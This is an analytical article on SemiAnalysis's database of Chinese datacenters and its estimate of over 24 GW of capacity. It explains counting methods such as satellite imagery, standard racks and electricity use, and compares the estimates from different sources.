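# SemiAnalysis's map of China's AI datacenter boom

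## What did SemiAnalysis publish, and what does it claim?

The SemiAnalysis China Datacenter Model is a commercial database of more than 1,000 datacenter facilities in China and the more than 60 companies that operate them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that specializes in semiconductors and AI, launched it on 25 September 2026 with a long introductory report. A datacenter is a building or group of buildings that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. The industry usually measures a datacenter's size in units of electrical power, because power limits how many computers it can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts.

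China's AI services run in these buildings, including Doubao, a chatbot made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that has 345 million monthly users. Outsiders have had trouble counting the buildings. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, the report that came with the launch, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) attribute this to secrecy and language. The biggest tenant, ByteDance, is private and files no annual report with US regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

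### The firm and its customers

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020 and still runs it. According to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, the firm had 85 employees in 11 countries by April 2026 and expected more than $100 million in revenue that year, up from $20 million the year before. SemiAnalysis says its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers. Most pay nothing, and a minority pay $500 a year for the full articles. The firm earns more from the research and data it sells to hedge funds, government agencies, chip companies and hyperscalers, which run computing on a very large scale for their own services or for cloud customers, than it does from the newsletter.

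Many of these customers are also companies that SemiAnalysis writes about. Patel also holds shares in about 20 startups. A former employee alleges in a lawsuit that Patel wanted the firm's research to include inside information about Fluidstack, a cloud provider for which Patel had raised money. In a counterclaim, Patel attributes the employee's dismissal to misconduct. The dispute, as Wallstreetcn describes it, does not concern China. A more ordinary reason for care with the China figures is that a firm selling data on a market benefits if people think the market is large and poorly understood. However, some of the buyers own or rent datacenters themselves, so they are well placed to notice wrong figures.

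The China database extends SemiAnalysis' older *Datacenter Industry Model*, a dataset of individual sites with history from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. Customers get it as an Excel workbook with access to a dashboard, and the firm updates it every quarter. A hyperscaler might use it to see how much its rivals are building and leasing. A maker of chips or cooling equipment can use it to plan deliveries, and an investor can compare what companies have promised with what has been built.

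At the time of the China launch, this global model held more than 5,000 facilities in the United States, Latin America, the rest of Asia, and the combined region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. SemiAnalysis was already advertising regional totals for China as part of the model in August, so Everlyn and colleagues slightly overstated the change when they wrote that until the launch "it stopped at the border of China." The older product probably had aggregate figures and some major sites in China, but no building-by-building survey of the country. By mid-November the firm was advertising more than 6,000 facilities worldwide. The increase roughly matches the thousand Chinese facilities, though SemiAnalysis gives no reason for it.

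### The launch report

Only part of *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* is free to read. The free part introduces the Chinese datacenter industry and its history, then describes construction moving inland under "Eastern Data, Western Compute" (EDWC), the national policy of serving the populous east from computing hubs that include sites in the energy-rich west. The paid part covers ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei in turn, describing each company's AI strategy and the datacenters it leases or builds.

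Newsletter subscribers do not get the database, because SemiAnalysis sells its industry models separately through its sales team. According to Everlyn and colleagues, buyers of the China model receive a quarterly delivery schedule through 2032 for every facility, the tenants of each building, a record of leases signed and delivered, and a map. The public can therefore read the totals and some of the reasoning behind them, but can't check the database rows that add up to those totals.

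At launch, the database covered buildings and their tenants. The number of AI chips in those buildings is a separate estimate, which matters to anyone using the database to measure China's AI strength. SemiAnalysis listed "AI capacity" at launch among the layers it still planned to add, along with power, suppliers and an analysis of supply and demand.

SemiAnalysis set out to test two beliefs, which it calls "lazy assumptions": that China's datacenter capacity is large, and that its datacenters are empty. The first was more vague than wrong, since published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. The second came from a run of stories about idle facilities. TechSpot, for example, reported in 2025 on empty datacenters left behind by China's AI craze, and quoted an observer who expected the central government to accept them as "a necessary evil" on the way to an important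 capability.

The free part contains all the main findings. SemiAnalysis puts China's datacenter capacity at over 24 GW, second to the United States. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of it and rents nearly all of that space. Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW datacenter in under 12 months. Vacancy is high even though companies are short of capacity suited to AI.

Everlyn and colleagues support the first belief and put a number on it. They accept part of the second. They agree that vacancy is high, and add that developers compete heavily on price and that export restrictions limit the supply of chips, but they don't think empty halls mean weak demand. They argue that the industry grew up serving small customers, which left it with too much space of one kind and too little of another.

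### The terms, in one imagined building

SemiAnalysis uses IT capacity in its global model and describes the China model as "built to the same standard". IT capacity is the electrical power that a datacenter can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses, so the grid connection has to be larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that in a 400 MW datacenter about 90% of the power reaches the hardware, with the rest going to cooling, networking, lights and other needs. At that ratio, a datacenter with 100 MW of IT capacity would draw about 111 MW when full, and either figure could correctly be given as its size. The difference would be larger in a less efficient building.

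The servers sit in racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. A 100 MW datacenter can power 10,000 racks if each draws 10 kilowatts. Racks packed with AI chips can draw far more, and at 100 kilowatts each, the same datacenter could power only 1,000. The number of racks is therefore a poor guide to a datacenter's size without the power per rack.

The developer in this example doesn't need the computing itself and wants tenants. Renting datacenter space and power to companies that install their own servers is called colocation. A retail landlord would split the building among hundreds of customers, such as banks, hospitals and game studios, each with a few racks. A wholesale landlord would rent whole halls, or the entire 100 MW, to a single customer such as ByteDance. A hall laid out for many small customers with low-power racks is hard to convert for one enormous cluster of AI chips.

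If Alibaba had put up the building for its own servers, it would count as self-build, meaning capacity that a company builds and owns instead of leasing. Hyperscalers have 44% of the world's datacenter capacity, with over half of that in buildings they own, according to Synergy Research Group figures reproduced in TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. ByteDance, by contrast, rents nearly all the capacity it uses in China. Because a building's owner and user can be different companies, adding up company figures can count the same capacity twice. If ByteDance rents the imagined building, its 100 MW belongs in both the landlord's portfolio and ByteDance's footprint, but the country has gained only 100 MW.

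Timing causes as much confusion as ownership. A building is an announced project when its developer first issues a press release, and it may never be built. Once it has an expected delivery date, SemiAnalysis can add it to the dated pipeline of undelivered capacity. The firm has harshly criticized people who confuse the two categories. In an article on the US market, it complained of developers who publicize sites after only a rough guess at the available power, often before they have raised money, studied the grid connection or ordered equipment. It said it keeps low-probability sites out of its timelines.

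The building's full capacity counts as delivered once the developer has finished it and handed it over, even if no servers are running. Tenants often sign well before that. For example, VNET, a Chinese landlord listed in the US, had 486 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of 2024 and planned to add 400 to 450 MW during 2025, with orders already in place for 83% of the addition (S&P Global, 2025). After the handover, the tenant still has to install its servers. This had typically taken 12 to 24 months, but S&P Global thought the rush into AI could cut it to as little as six.

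Vacancy and utilization are two further measures of how full a datacenter is. Vacancy is the share of delivered space or power that no customer has taken, so if ByteDance signs for 70 MW of a 100 MW building and no one takes the rest, vacancy is 30%. GDS, another large Chinese landlord, reported commitments for 91.9% of its area in service in 2024, or about 8% vacancy. Utilization is the share of installed computing power, or of available chip-hours, that is actually in use. It can be low in a fully leased building if the tenant's chips sit idle half the day, and it is sometimes high in a half-empty building because the chips installed there run constantly. It is not always clear whether reports of "empty" Chinese datacenters refer to high vacancy or low utilization.

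The last unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). AI processors differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, that would have the same computing power. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a VNET site in Inner Mongolia holds about 123,000 H100e on 221 MW of IT capacity and that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. At the same density, the imagined 100 MW building would hold about 56,000 H100e. Different chips would change that figure even if the building and its power supply stayed the same, so megawatts alone are not enough to determine how much AI computing a country has.

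### After the launch

The trade press covered the report in early October, leading with ByteDance. Datacenter Dynamics ran the story and asked ByteDance for comment. Bianews followed in Chinese on 6 October with *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), and ServerNews in Russian the next day with *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Both articles noted that exact figures for ByteDance's capacity are hard to obtain because the company is private. Neither made its own count, so the coverage repeated SemiAnalysis's numbers without confirming them.

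Some details changed in news coverage. Everlyn and colleagues had forecast that the capacity Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad would double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4 GW. ServerNews reported 4 GW as the current level and said it would double by 2029, which would make the 2029 figure about twice the original forecast. Bianews's wording on this point was ambiguous. It also described the 20 GW of pipeline projects with delivery dates as under construction, although a project can have a delivery date before construction starts.

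SemiAnalysis returned to the subject on 7 November with a field report, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author was again Everlyn, now signing as Everlyn Tan. The report describes a September visit to Galaxy, a campus in the city of Ulanqab with a planned IT capacity of up to 800 MW. The campus's owner, the wind-turbine maker Envision, had delivered the first 120 MW in August, and the rest was still under construction.

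By then the China model covered more than 70 operators, up from more than 60 at launch, but the number of facilities was still given as "over 1,000". Tan and colleagues do not explain the change. SemiAnalysis may have added several small companies with few sites each, or the facility count may have grown without reaching the next round number. Tan and colleagues also wrote that their data "tells a different story" from the many accounts that portray Inner Mongolia's datacenter halls as empty, and promised a further report on the region.

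## How can outsiders count a country's datacenters?

SemiAnalysis counts China's datacenters from the bottom up, one building at a time. For each datacenter it finds, it estimates how much power the computers can use, works out when the building opened or will open, and identifies the tenant. It then adds up the results to get a national total. This is slower than converting a national statistic into megawatts, but anyone who doubts the figure for a particular building can, in principle, go and look at it.

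### From one building to a total

Most searches begin with text, such as a press release, a local news story or a permit. The text often gives only a city or county, so the analyst then searches satellite images for the site. From above, a datacenter is easy to confuse with a warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, what distinguishes it is the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Chinese substations are often inside their own buildings, with only the cables visible.

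The cooling equipment is also the best clue to the building's power. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building can't run more computers than its cooling system can handle. Epoch took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for a building is then:

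IT capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula includes an overhead because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. A hypothetical building with 60 chillers that each remove 1 MW of heat, and an overhead of 1.2, would have an IT capacity of 50 MW. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW.

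The model gives poor estimates if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too high for a building of that size.

Analysts date a building by comparing images taken over months or years and noting when workers clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis did this for a site in New Jersey. The developer had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. An image from 15 December showed workers still installing the cooling units for the second 25 MW, so the firm concluded that only about 25 MW was running.

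To count datacenters that don't exist yet, an analyst has to decide which plans to believe. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of these: land, a source of power, and permits.

Satellite images are little help in identifying a datacenter's tenant, because a hall full of ByteDance's servers looks the same from above as one full of Alibaba's. To identify the tenant, analysts need landlords' filings, press reports or contacts who know the site.

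### What SemiAnalysis discloses about its sources

SemiAnalysis says its global model draws on property records, permits, data on power use, satellite images and documents requested under the US Freedom of Information Act. Computer-vision software helps to read the satellite images, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say the firm trained the software on hundreds of thousands of such images. The firm follows each site from land purchase to running servers, using different evidence at each stage, and finally checks the buildings against shipments of AI chips. If an operator has received far more chips than its known buildings could power, one of the estimates is wrong or the firm has missed a building.

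Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis orders satellite images of particular sites on particular days, visits some sites in person, and uses AI agents to monitor thousands of local government and utility websites. They also say the firm does not disclose its full method.

It is less clear how much of this applies to China. Everlyn and colleagues describe the China model as "bottom-up and building by building", but the free part of their report doesn't list its sources. SemiAnalysis has openly confirmed that it uses fieldwork in China. Tan and colleagues describe their September visit to the Galaxy campus as part of "ongoing fieldwork" for the model. They also cite a local report of 22 datacenter projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers in the surrounding industrial zone.

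Satellite images are very likely another source, since the firm already has the software and commercial satellites photograph China too. Permits and information requests are more doubtful, because the American model draws heavily on county records and the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Chinese governments. Some Chinese documents do reach outsiders, though. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg found tender documents and filings for 36 datacenters in China's western deserts, with plans for more than 115,000 high-end Nvidia chips. Such documents are good evidence of a plan, but US export restrictions made it doubtful that the developers could get the chips.

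China's secrecy hampers a count most when analysts try to identify tenants. ByteDance files no annual report that analysts could compare with their list of its buildings, so they have to rely on landlords, and even the listed ones withhold a lot. On its first-quarter earnings call, VNET (2026) told investors that it had 907 MW of wholesale capacity in service, of which customers were using 687 MW, and another 516 MW under construction. But it described the buyer behind its two largest new orders, for 110 MW and 400 MW, only as "an Internet customer". It referred to buildings by codes such as N-OR Campus 02A and placed both orders in the "Greater Beijing Area", which in VNET's usage seems to include Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Analysts have to work through all this, often in Chinese, even though VNET is unusually open, and unlisted landlords don't have to publish any of these details.

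According to Everlyn and colleagues, SemiAnalysis identifies tenants building by building and, where it can't, allocates capacity using the customer mix of the leading operators. They don't explain the procedure in the free part of their article, but it presumably works something like this: if a landlord has 500 MW in ten buildings and one customer accounts for 40% of its business, the analyst assigns 200 MW to that customer without saying which buildings it is in. The customer's national total could then be about right even if nobody knows where its servers are. It could also be wrong, for instance if the 40% is a share of revenue and that customer pays less per megawatt than the others.

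Besides the quarterly delivery schedules, the model gives each facility's construction status, splits each hyperscaler's capacity into self-built and leased, and forecasts how much power the buildings will draw. It tracks lease signings separately from deliveries. A landlord can sign a 400 MW order in one quarter and hand over the space in pieces over the following years, so measuring capacity by signings would count halls that haven't been built yet.

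### A public example: VNET's campus in Ulanqab

Nobody outside SemiAnalysis and its customers can follow the firm's reasoning for a particular Chinese building, but outsiders can follow Epoch AI's for VNET Bayin, the Ulanqab campus with an estimated 221 MW of IT capacity. Epoch publishes satellite images of the campus with labels on the buildings, cooling units, substation and backup power. Data Center Map's directory entry for what is probably the same site, *VNET Ulanqab Super Intelligent Computing Flagship Base*, lists its exact location as not public.

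According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing the land in March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were going up, with chillers in place but no finished roofs. Epoch judged building 1 structurally complete in April, allowed three months for fitting it out, and counted its 38 MW from July. It treated buildings 2 and 5 the same way, which brought the total to 171 MW in November. Building 4 raised it to 221 MW in December.

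The three months are an assumption, and an optimistic one compared with S&P Global's minimum of six. If the tenant took six months, the campus reached 221 MW in March 2026 instead of December 2025.

Analysts can sometimes find direct signs that a building is running. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) looked for water vapor above cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images.

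The figure of 221 MW also looks more exact than it is. Based on product specifications, a cooling system's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate. In practice the model has been more accurate, with predictions between 77% and 118% of the reference figure where Epoch had one. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy a bit, because Epoch used the same reference data to tune it. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates of IT capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for VNET Bayin means between 158 and 309 MW.

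The estimate may also be out of date. Epoch updated the entry on 30 October 2026, but its latest image is from 6 May. VNET had told investors that it would deliver about 250 MW in the second and third quarters, and that most of its deliveries over the coming year would be in Ulanqab. VNET (2026) reported that its company-wide wholesale capacity in service had risen to 1,007 MW by the end of June. Some of that increase may well be at VNET Bayin.

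Epoch projects that the campus will reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, but its notes put the completion of the nine-building section in "late 2027 or early 2028", with two more buildings to follow later. Construction has slowed. The first five buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, while workers cleared the land for buildings 6 to 9 in late 2024 and still hadn't finished the structures by mid-2026.

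Epoch counted four buildings as operational in 2026, averaging 55 MW each. For the campus to reach 700 MW, the other five would have to average 96 MW, so they would need to be much larger than the first four or have much denser cooling. The third quarter of 2027 is probably the early end of the range.

Epoch lists ByteDance as the owner of the chips and the user of the campus, but marks both as "speculative". VNET has said that the campus is for large language models, including training them, which fits ByteDance but also its competitors. Bianews relays reports that ByteDance signed a 500 MW deal with VNET in 2026. VNET attributes 510 MW to an unnamed internet customer, which is probably ByteDance given how close the figures are. But the orders date from 2026, and the four buildings that Epoch counts were complete in 2025, so the deal is better evidence of who will move into VNET's next buildings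 than of who is using these.

### Where counts go wrong

Double counting is the most obvious danger, and it can happen with orders as well as leased buildings. VNET reported 517 MW of new wholesale orders in early 2026 and 516 MW under construction, but customers had already committed to 85.8% of the space under construction. The two figures probably overlap a lot, so adding them would overstate VNET's growth. Everlyn and colleagues say that their two lease trackers are "on one reconciled basis", which ought to prevent double counting, but only a buyer of the trackers can check.

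Announced phases can inflate a total even more. VNET Bayin is part of a company program to build 10 GW by 2036, about 45 times the capacity Epoch thinks was running at the site in May. In the United States, Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose developer had promised the first 300 MW in 2026.

Outsiders who know where a site is can check for this kind of error without access to the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a price of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer for commercial images. Its case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, found inconsistencies between company announcements and what was visible on the ground. The report's author had contributed to Epoch's database and may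 therefore favor the method, but readers can buy images and repeat the analysis.

Outsiders have a much harder time catching errors about tenants. Tan and colleagues walked around Galaxy, but the free part of their report identifies its tenants only as "two internet giants". Naming the wrong tenant changes how analysts divide the national total among companies, but not the total itself. A single mistake would have little effect. ByteDance's total is a fifth of 24 GW, or 4.8 GW, so wrongly assigning all of VNET Bayin to it would raise that figure by less than 5%. A flaw in the customer-mix allocations would be more serious, because it could affect many buildings at once.

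Small sites are easy to miss. Epoch acknowledges that datacenters below 100 MW could add up to significant AI computing capacity, and it estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Such gaps are tolerable in a project about the largest AI sites but a bigger problem for a national count. SemiAnalysis's 24 GW, divided among 1,000 facilities, comes to about 24 MW each, and some of those facilities may not have opened yet. The Federation of American Scientists warns that small and medium-sized datacenters may occupy existing buildings in cities, without the features that make a large campus recognizable from above. SemiAnalysis has probably found many of its smaller entries in company documents and directories. Any that it missed would make the true total higher than 24 GW, but outsiders can't check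 for missing sites because they can't see the list.

### The seller and its customers

Anyone can download Epoch's data and reuse it with credit, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Readers can therefore notice that the date of the 700 MW projection doesn't quite match the notes below it. SemiAnalysis's database of 1,000 Chinese facilities surely contains similar slips, but only paying customers can find them. The public can compare VNET's reported 1,007 MW with a satellite count, for example, but not with SemiAnalysis's own figure for VNET.

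The need to keep customers limits how far SemiAnalysis could exaggerate, even if it gains from a striking result. For example, a cooling supplier planning deliveries to a campus would soon find out if the campus didn't exist. The firm also points to its record in the United States, where Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it warned clients about delays at the developer Core Scientific before they became public in the results of its tenant, CoreWeave. They also say that over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for the North American datacenters that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation. The warning is decent evidence of skill, but the small revisions are weaker evidence because a stable forecast can still be wrong.

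This record is also entirely American, and customers are probably less able to check the China data. Large US technology companies know much less about datacenters in Ulanqab than about their own. Chinese landlords and equipment makers know more, but each knows mainly its own sites, and a customer that finds a mistake has more reason to tell SemiAnalysis than to tell the public. Customers also have most reason to check the sites they plan to supply, rent or invest in. Few stand to lose money if the national total is really 20 GW or 28 GW, so they have probably checked the headline number less closely than the entries for large new campuses.

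## How large is China's datacenter capacity, and why do estimates differ so much?

SemiAnalysis puts China's delivered datacenter capacity at over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States, about 15 GW in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and about 2 GW in Latin America. These add up to about 111 GW, of which China has about 22% and the United States about half. The total may leave out some countries, such as Canada, which doesn't obviously belong to any of these regions.

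The US figure is for the end of 2026, so when Everlyn and colleagues published it in September, it included buildings that weren't finished. The free part of their report gives no date for the Chinese figure. If that figure is for September, the comparison slightly understates China's share. With another 2 GW delivered by December, the share would be 23%.

Dates matter far more when the other estimate is a few years old. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that builders will add more than 50 GW worldwide in 2027, which they say equals everything built up to 2024. In a market growing that fast, a figure that was correct in 2023 can be much too low today.

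### Delivered, dated and announced

China's 24 GW of delivered capacity excludes about 20 GW of planned projects with scheduled dates and about 30 GW that developers have only announced. Including both gives about 74 GW, three times the delivered capacity. That total is higher than the 56 GW figure for the United States only because the US figure excludes projects planned for after 2026.

SemiAnalysis doesn't say in the free part when the 20 GW will come online. The database's delivery schedules run to 2032, so an even spread would mean a little over 3 GW a year. Most of it is probably due sooner than an even spread would suggest, because developers who can finish a 100 MW building in under a year have little reason to set dates five years ahead. Even if all 20 GW came online in 2027, it would be less than half of what SemiAnalysis expects worldwide that year.

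Published figures often mix these categories. *全国500座智算中心*, by the Chinese commentary account 赛格大道 (2026), gives 12.5 GW for the city of Ulanqab, which would be half the national total. That figure combines operating and planned capacity, and only about 1.2 GW was online in 2025.

### The source of the 32 and 40 GW

English-language trade material often gives China's datacenter capacity as 32 GW at the end of 2025 and 40 GW at the end of 2026. Both numbers come from the Norwegian energy consultancy Rystad Energy, which reported the first as installed capacity and the second as a projection in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Rystad expects 28 GW of new projects to come online by 2030, which would bring the total from 32 GW to 60 GW.

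Raymond (2026) soon presented the projection as fact, writing in June in *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* that capacity had already "reached roughly 40 GW", without giving a source. Raymond's employer, Blackridge Research, sells market research on the same subject, and its *China Data Center Market Report (Q1 2026)* (2026) puts capacity at about 37 GW in 2025. The firm's pages differ by 5 GW for that year.

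Selvaraju and colleagues don't say whether their gigawatts are IT capacity or the total power of the datacenters, including cooling. The ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). A datacenter that draws 1.42 MW from the grid to run 1 MW of computers has a PUE of 1.42, which was the national average in June 2025, according to a vice-minister of industry and information technology whose speech appears in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). If Rystad's figures are total power, then at that average its 32 GW is 22.5 GW of IT capacity, and its 40 GW is 28 GW.

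If Rystad's estimate for September 2026 refers to total power, it is equivalent to around 27 GW of IT capacity, not far above SemiAnalysis's "over 24 GW". If it refers to IT capacity, the two firms' estimates differ by about 14 GW.

### Counting racks

The Chinese government measures datacenters in "standard racks". A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so a cabinet that can supply 10 kilowatts should count as four. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, states the unit in its white paper *数据中心白皮书* (2022). The conversion is simple:

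IT capacity = number of standard racks × 2.5 kW

The academy counted 5.2 million racks at the end of 2021, or 13 GW. The vice-minister said in the speech that there were 10.85 million in June 2025, or 27 GW. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, reported more than 13.73 million at the end of that year, or 34 GW, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The latest count, for June 2026, is 15.56 million, or 39 GW. It comes from a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which the Chongqing news site 华龙网 reprinted as *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026).

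The official count covers racks in operating datacenters, whether or not they contain servers. It therefore measures delivered capacity and should be comparable with SemiAnalysis's figure, but it is about 15 GW higher.

China's 15.56 million racks are units of measurement, not physical cabinets, and confusing the two greatly inflates the estimate. The academy's white paper reproduces a 2020 survey in which the most common racks worldwide supplied 5 to 9 kilowatts. Multiplying China's total by 7 kilowatts would wrongly give 109 GW, about as much as SemiAnalysis finds in the whole world.

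It is just as easy to undercount. Raymond lists a planned 1 GW datacenter in Ningxia with "approximately 50,000 standard racks", but that works out at 20 kilowatts each, so these are obviously physical cabinets. At the official 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the project would have 400,000 racks. If a local office reported 50,000 to the ministry, the national count would miss seven-eighths of the site's capacity. This kind of error is becoming more serious as AI servers pack more power into the same space. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), found that the power density of AI servers grew elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

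Old datacenters can inflate the count instead. According to the academy, the city of Beijing planned in 2021 to phase out backup-storage datacenters with certain failings, including an average of less than 2.5 kilowatts per rack. If an operator reports each of those low-power racks as a full standard rack, the statistics overstate power capacity. Local officials have a motive to let this pass, since 赛格大道 reports that their superiors judge them on the number of racks, along with investment and computing power.

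It is hard to say which kind of error is larger, but the growth of the official count looks suspicious. The count rose by 4.7 million racks in the year to June 2026, equivalent to almost 12 GW, or half of all the capacity SemiAnalysis has found in China. Rystad expects only 8 GW of growth in all of 2026.

### Working back from electricity

Electricity use offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's list of buildings. The calculation is:

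IT capacity = yearly electricity use ÷ hours in a year ÷ PUE ÷ load

Load here means the average power the computers draw, as a share of IT capacity. It is below 100% because some racks are empty and the servers in the others don't always run at full power.

Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that datacenters used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gives the country's total as 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), which makes the datacenters' share about 124 TWh. That is an average of 14.2 GW over the year, and dividing by the PUE of 1.42 leaves 10 GW for the computers.

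The load is harder to find. The central government's action plan for green datacenters, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target of at least 60% rack occupancy by the end of 2025. A glossary from the Beijing city government, *名词解释*, defines rack occupancy as the number of racks in use divided by the total. If the country met the target exactly and the occupied racks drew 70% of the power available to them, the load would be 42%, and the 10 GW of average use would imply 24 GW of capacity.

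This matches SemiAnalysis's total only because of the choice of 70%. At 50%, the load would be 30% and the capacity 33 GW, close to the official rack count for the end of 2025. The comparison is also flawed because the electricity figure covers all of 2025, when China had fewer datacenters than when SemiAnalysis published its total.

The same arithmetic gives a weak clue to whether Rystad's 32 GW is IT capacity or total power. If it is IT capacity, the computers drew an average of 31% of it in 2025. If it is total power, the datacenters drew 44%, which seems more plausible. Both percentages are a little low because capacity grew during the year. Rystad also expects datacenters to be busier in 2030, when it forecasts that 60 GW of capacity will use 289 TWh. The average draw from the grid would then rise from 44% of installed capacity to 55%.

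The IEA's figures imply consumption close to Rystad's 124 TWh. In *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA projects that Chinese datacenters will use about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. It describes this as a 170% increase, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. Spencer and Singh put worldwide growth at 17% in 2025. At that rate, Chinese datacenters would have used about 120 TWh that year.

The agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are right. The IEA itself warns of "substantial uncertainty" about how much electricity datacenters consume today, and Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* found estimates for China in 2025 ranging from about 100 to 200 TWh. At loads between 40% and 60%, that range is consistent with a capacity of 13 to 40 GW.

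Electricity use can't settle whether China has 24 or 39 GW, but it does rule out much lower and much higher figures. A fleet of 4 GW running at full power all year would use about 50 TWh, half the lowest estimate of what China's datacenters use. The 109 GW figure, which comes from mistaking standard racks for cabinets, would mean more than 500 TWh even at 40% load, or about 5% of China's electricity.

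### Why petaflops don't help

Chinese officials increasingly prefer to report computing power, in petaflops or exaflops. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The vice-minister's speech gave 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that the ministry's figure a year later was 2,185 exaflops, an increase of 177%. The Xinhua article *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) quotes a ministry official who put the total at 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026.

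The number of standard racks grew by only 43% in the year to June 2026, so computing power evidently doesn't track building size. An operator can replace old chips with faster ones and multiply a hall's computing power without adding electrical capacity.

The power needed for one exaflop varies widely. The Beijing glossary equates one exaflop with 500,000 mainstream server processors, which would draw 100 MW at 200 watts each. An Nvidia H100 performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so a thousand of them would also make an exaflop. They would need less than 2 MW at the density that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's campus in Ulanqab. Part of this fiftyfold difference comes from precision, since a chip can do more calculations per second if each one uses fewer digits. The glossary doesn't specify what precision it assumes.

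The datacenter cluster at Qingyang, in Gansu province, shows how official rack counts and computing figures can imply different power capacities. CCTV reported that the cluster has more than 110,000 standard racks and 306,000 petaflops of computing power, nearly all for AI. That is about 12% of the country's AI computing power in 0.7% of its racks. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the racks would provide 275 MW, but the chips would need about 550 MW at the density of VNET's campus. Qingyang may have reported cabinets instead of standard racks, or counted its petaflops at a lower precision. Its chips could also be more efficient, although export restrictions make that less likely.

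Government agencies don't entirely agree either. ServerNews reports more than 2,450 exaflops at the end of July, citing the National Development and Reform Commission, while 赛格大道 gives the same figure for June and attributes it to the National Data Administration. If the July date is right, China added at least 265 exaflops in one month and then about 140 over the next two. It seems more likely that the agencies count different things than that growth slowed so sharply.

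### How much of the gap remains

The table converts the main estimates to a single unit, using a PUE of 1.42 and loads of 40% to 60% for those based on electricity consumption.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Published figure | Approximate IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Not given (published September 2026) | Delivered capacity | Over 24 GW | Over 24 GW |
| Official count, via 华龙网 | June 2026 | Racks in operating datacenters | 15.56 million | 39 GW |
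| Selvaraju and colleagues | End of 2025 | Installed capacity | 32 GW | 23 GW if total power, 32 GW if IT |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | 2025 | Electricity use | About 124 TWh | 17–25 GW |
| IEA | 2024 | Electricity use | About 103 TWh | 14–21 GW |

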